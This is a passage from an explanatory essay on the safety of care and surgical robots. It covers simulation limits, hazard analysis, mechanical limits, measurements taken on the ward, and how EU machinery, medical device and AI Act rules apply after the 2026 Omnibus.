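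The gain depends on knowing p(x). If real patients grab the rail in one lift out of 100, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, however many lifts the computer simulates. The simulated patient must also pull like a real one. An event that nobody put into the simulator has a q(x) of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore regard good simulation results as necessary before laboratory trials, but not as proof that a robot will be reliable in a care home.

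### Protection that works whatever the cause

Hazard analysis can help protect against some causes of harm that nobody has foreseen, because it can start from the harm itself. One obvious harm with a lifting robot is that the patient falls. She may fall because a motor loses power, the program crashes, her gown slips or she twists in the robot's arms, and engineers will probably miss some other cause. But if she also wears a sling that can hold her weight, it will catch her in many of these cases, including some that the engineers did not list. The method still depends on who draws up the list. HoLLiE's developers did not plan for patients who faint, a risk that a ward nurse would probably have raised early on.

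Mechanical limits work similarly. A delivery robot of Moxi's weight has a kinetic energy of 68 joules at 1 metre per second and about 6 joules at 0.3 metres per second. If its gearing limits it to the lower speed, no mistake by its neural network can make it drive into someone faster than that on a level floor. Gears and neural networks also fail for different reasons, so independence is a far more plausible assumption for their failures than for those of two programs.

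Because testing has limits, Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design critical systems so that others can check them. Mathematical proof is practical only if the design suits it, and a reliability calculation is practical only if few components interact. An engineer can check a short program that slows the arm when the force on it exceeds a limit, but nobody can go through the five billion weights of π0.7 one by one.

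Such limits are good at preventing harm from too much force or speed, but they don't help a patient who needs the robot to act. An arm with a low force limit may be unable to hold someone who slips. A slow robot can also still trap a nurse in a lift.

### What to measure on the ward

Even after these tests, some dangerous situations will appear only in use, so a hospital needs to notice them early. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose four stages of evaluation: simulation, laboratory trials, pilot studies and long-term deployment. They recommend tracking the same core measures at every stage, including near misses, false alarms per resident per day, changes in carers' workload and the time the robot takes to recover from a fault. For long-term deployment, they add the average time between failures, the average time to repair and the number of remote resets.

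Near misses are especially useful because they are likely to be more common than injuries. If a robot stops a few inches from a resident three times in a month, staff can act before it hits anyone.

A robot's availability depends on how long each fault takes to fix as well as how often faults occur. The robot in Badalona needed staff help about once every 87 minutes of patrol. At that rate, it would be available 98% of the time if each fault took two minutes to fix (87/89), but only 81% if each took 20 minutes (87/107). A lifting robot should also be judged by its longest recovery, because the average could be 30 seconds even if one patient was left hanging in the air for ten minutes.

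Measurements taken while a robot is in use can justify giving it more freedom step by step, but they cannot prove that it is safe enough to start. A carer would stay beside it for the first few thousand transfers, and there would be a limit on which residents it may lift.

### What the law and standards require

In the European Union, the rules for a care robot depend largely on the purpose its maker states. A robot intended to treat patients or to compensate for an injury or disability is classed as a medical device, while most others are classed as machinery.

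The best-known standard for care robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for personal care robots. ISO is replacing it with a second edition on service robots in personal, professional and commercial use, and the final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft sets safety requirements that take physical contact between people and robots into account, but it is not intended for medical or industrial robots. Robotic surgery has a separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019. It covers basic safety and "essential performance", meaning functions whose loss or decline beyond the manufacturer's limits would create an unacceptable risk.

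The EU Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, reduce the risks, and keep collecting data after the sale. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered serious harm. For devices in the higher risk classes, an outside organisation called a notified body checks that the device meets the requirements. Manufacturers of most devices in the lowest class can declare this themselves.

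The EU's new machinery regulation will replace the old directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which both apply, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that the law sets the essential requirements, while European standards supply most of the technical detail.

Some of the new requirements directly concern unforeseen situations. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the farm machinery industry, describes those for autonomous mobile machines. These machines must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. They may also have a supervisor who receives their alerts and can stop them, restart them or bring them to a safe position. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the risk assessment must also consider how they will behave later on. Under the text reproduced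 by Certifico, manufacturers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which would be hard to do if a robot's only safeguard were a nurse watching it all night.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for robustness. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup plans are one way to achieve this. The article sets no maximum failure rate.

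The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how the AI Act applies. The high-risk requirements now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and on 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

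The Omnibus also stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these must reflect, among other things, risk management, data governance, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. Medical devices remain under the AI Act itself.

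The high-risk category covers AI that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, but only if the product needs an outside assessment. Under the new definition, a safety component is either meant to prevent harm or would endanger people if it failed. A network that detects patients so that the robot can stop for them is a safety component, but a program that picks the fastest corridor qualifies only if its failure would put someone in danger.

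| Robot | Main EU law | Specific safety standard | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor delivery robot | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | ISO 13482, more clearly once the revision is out | At most indirectly, through the machinery rules due by August 2028 |
| Lifting robot | Medical Device Regulation if intended for patients with an illness or disability, otherwise Machinery Regulation | ISO 13482 only if it is not a medical device | From August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs a notified body |
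| Feeding arm | Usually Medical Device Regulation, since it compensates for a disability | None of the two above | From August 2028, but only if it needs a notified body |
| Surgical robot | Medical Device Regulation | IEC 80601-2-77 | From August 2028, for AI that is a safety component or a device itself |

A medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements where these are more specific than the medical device requirements. The table also shows that Article 15 would not apply to a feeding arm in the lowest risk class, even if a neural network guided the fork into the user's mouth.

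### Planned changes to learned devices

In the United States, the FDA handles updates through a predetermined change control plan. Its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will implement and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The guidance is not binding and concerns medical devices, so it would be relevant to a surgical robot but normally not to Moxi. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes the maker specified at the first assessment.

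The maker of a surgical robot could, for instance, plan to retrain its image network for each new endoscope and release the update only if the network passed a fixed test. That would address the problem Yee and colleagues had when their network stopped recognising the phases of an operation. But the plan covers only changes the maker intends to make to the device. If a hospital buys a different endoscope without telling anyone, the plan has no effect until somebody notices.

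### Evidence about the unforeseen

None of these rules requires a maker to show, before selling a robot, how it copes with situations nobody foresaw. The Medical Device Regulation refers to known and foreseeable hazards, and the AI Act's risk management requirements refer to known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Under the Machinery Regulation, the maker of a self-evolving machine must consider hazards that are foreseeable when it goes on sale. Article 15 of the AI Act is broader because it includes faults in the system's surroundings whether or not anyone predicted them, but its wording, "as resilient as possible", doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. Incident reports cover unforeseen events, but only after they happen.

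This is partly unavoidable, but regulators could still ask for indirect evidence. A maker could use the Good-Turing estimate to report how often its robots still meet new types of situation, and have an outside team test them in situations the developers have not been told about. The maker could also show what the robot does by default when its monitor raises an alarm, and how long it can keep a patient safe while waiting for help. This evidence would not prove that the robot can handle every surprise, but a robot that met a new type of situation every other day in its pilot would clearly not be ready to lift people unattended.

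### Too weak or too strict

Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" and that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. The term is hard to apply to a network that learned everything before delivery and never changes on the ward, because its behaviour came from data rather than written instructions but no longer evolves.

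The deadline for the Machinery Regulation's new AI requirements also falls more than 18 months after the regulation starts to apply. Until there are machinery standards for AI, makers can show conformity by following AI Act standards, but the Omnibus cites delays in preparing those standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that there are no harmonised machinery standards on AI yet, but stresses that the essential safety requirements still apply. Makers must therefore build safe robots in 2027, with little official guidance on how to show that one that relies on machine learning is safe.

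Manufacturers see the vagueness of the new requirements as a reason for delay. In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry representatives warned that people may interpret and apply the requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, they wanted the AI provisions postponed until at least 24 months after the work on interpretation ends. They got part of what they wanted. The January 2027 start date remains, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a full exemption for machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, and a more limited mechanism for medical devices.

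Strict rules that keep a robot out of use also harm the carers and residents it could have helped. This is a better argument against such rules than the cost to manufacturers. Human care also fails sometimes. If carers with a hoist had a dangerous incident in one transfer out of 5,000 and a robot had one in 10,000 (both invented figures), the robot would halve the number of incidents, and a rule that delayed it for years would cause injuries.

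But the maker would have to show that its robot is that good, which would take the 30,000 clean runs. A start-up with three robots cannot complete that many before its first sale. It could complete them afterwards with a carer standing by to take over, as long as it counts every intervention and a regulator can see the figures. During that time, somebody would have to pay for both the robot and the carer.
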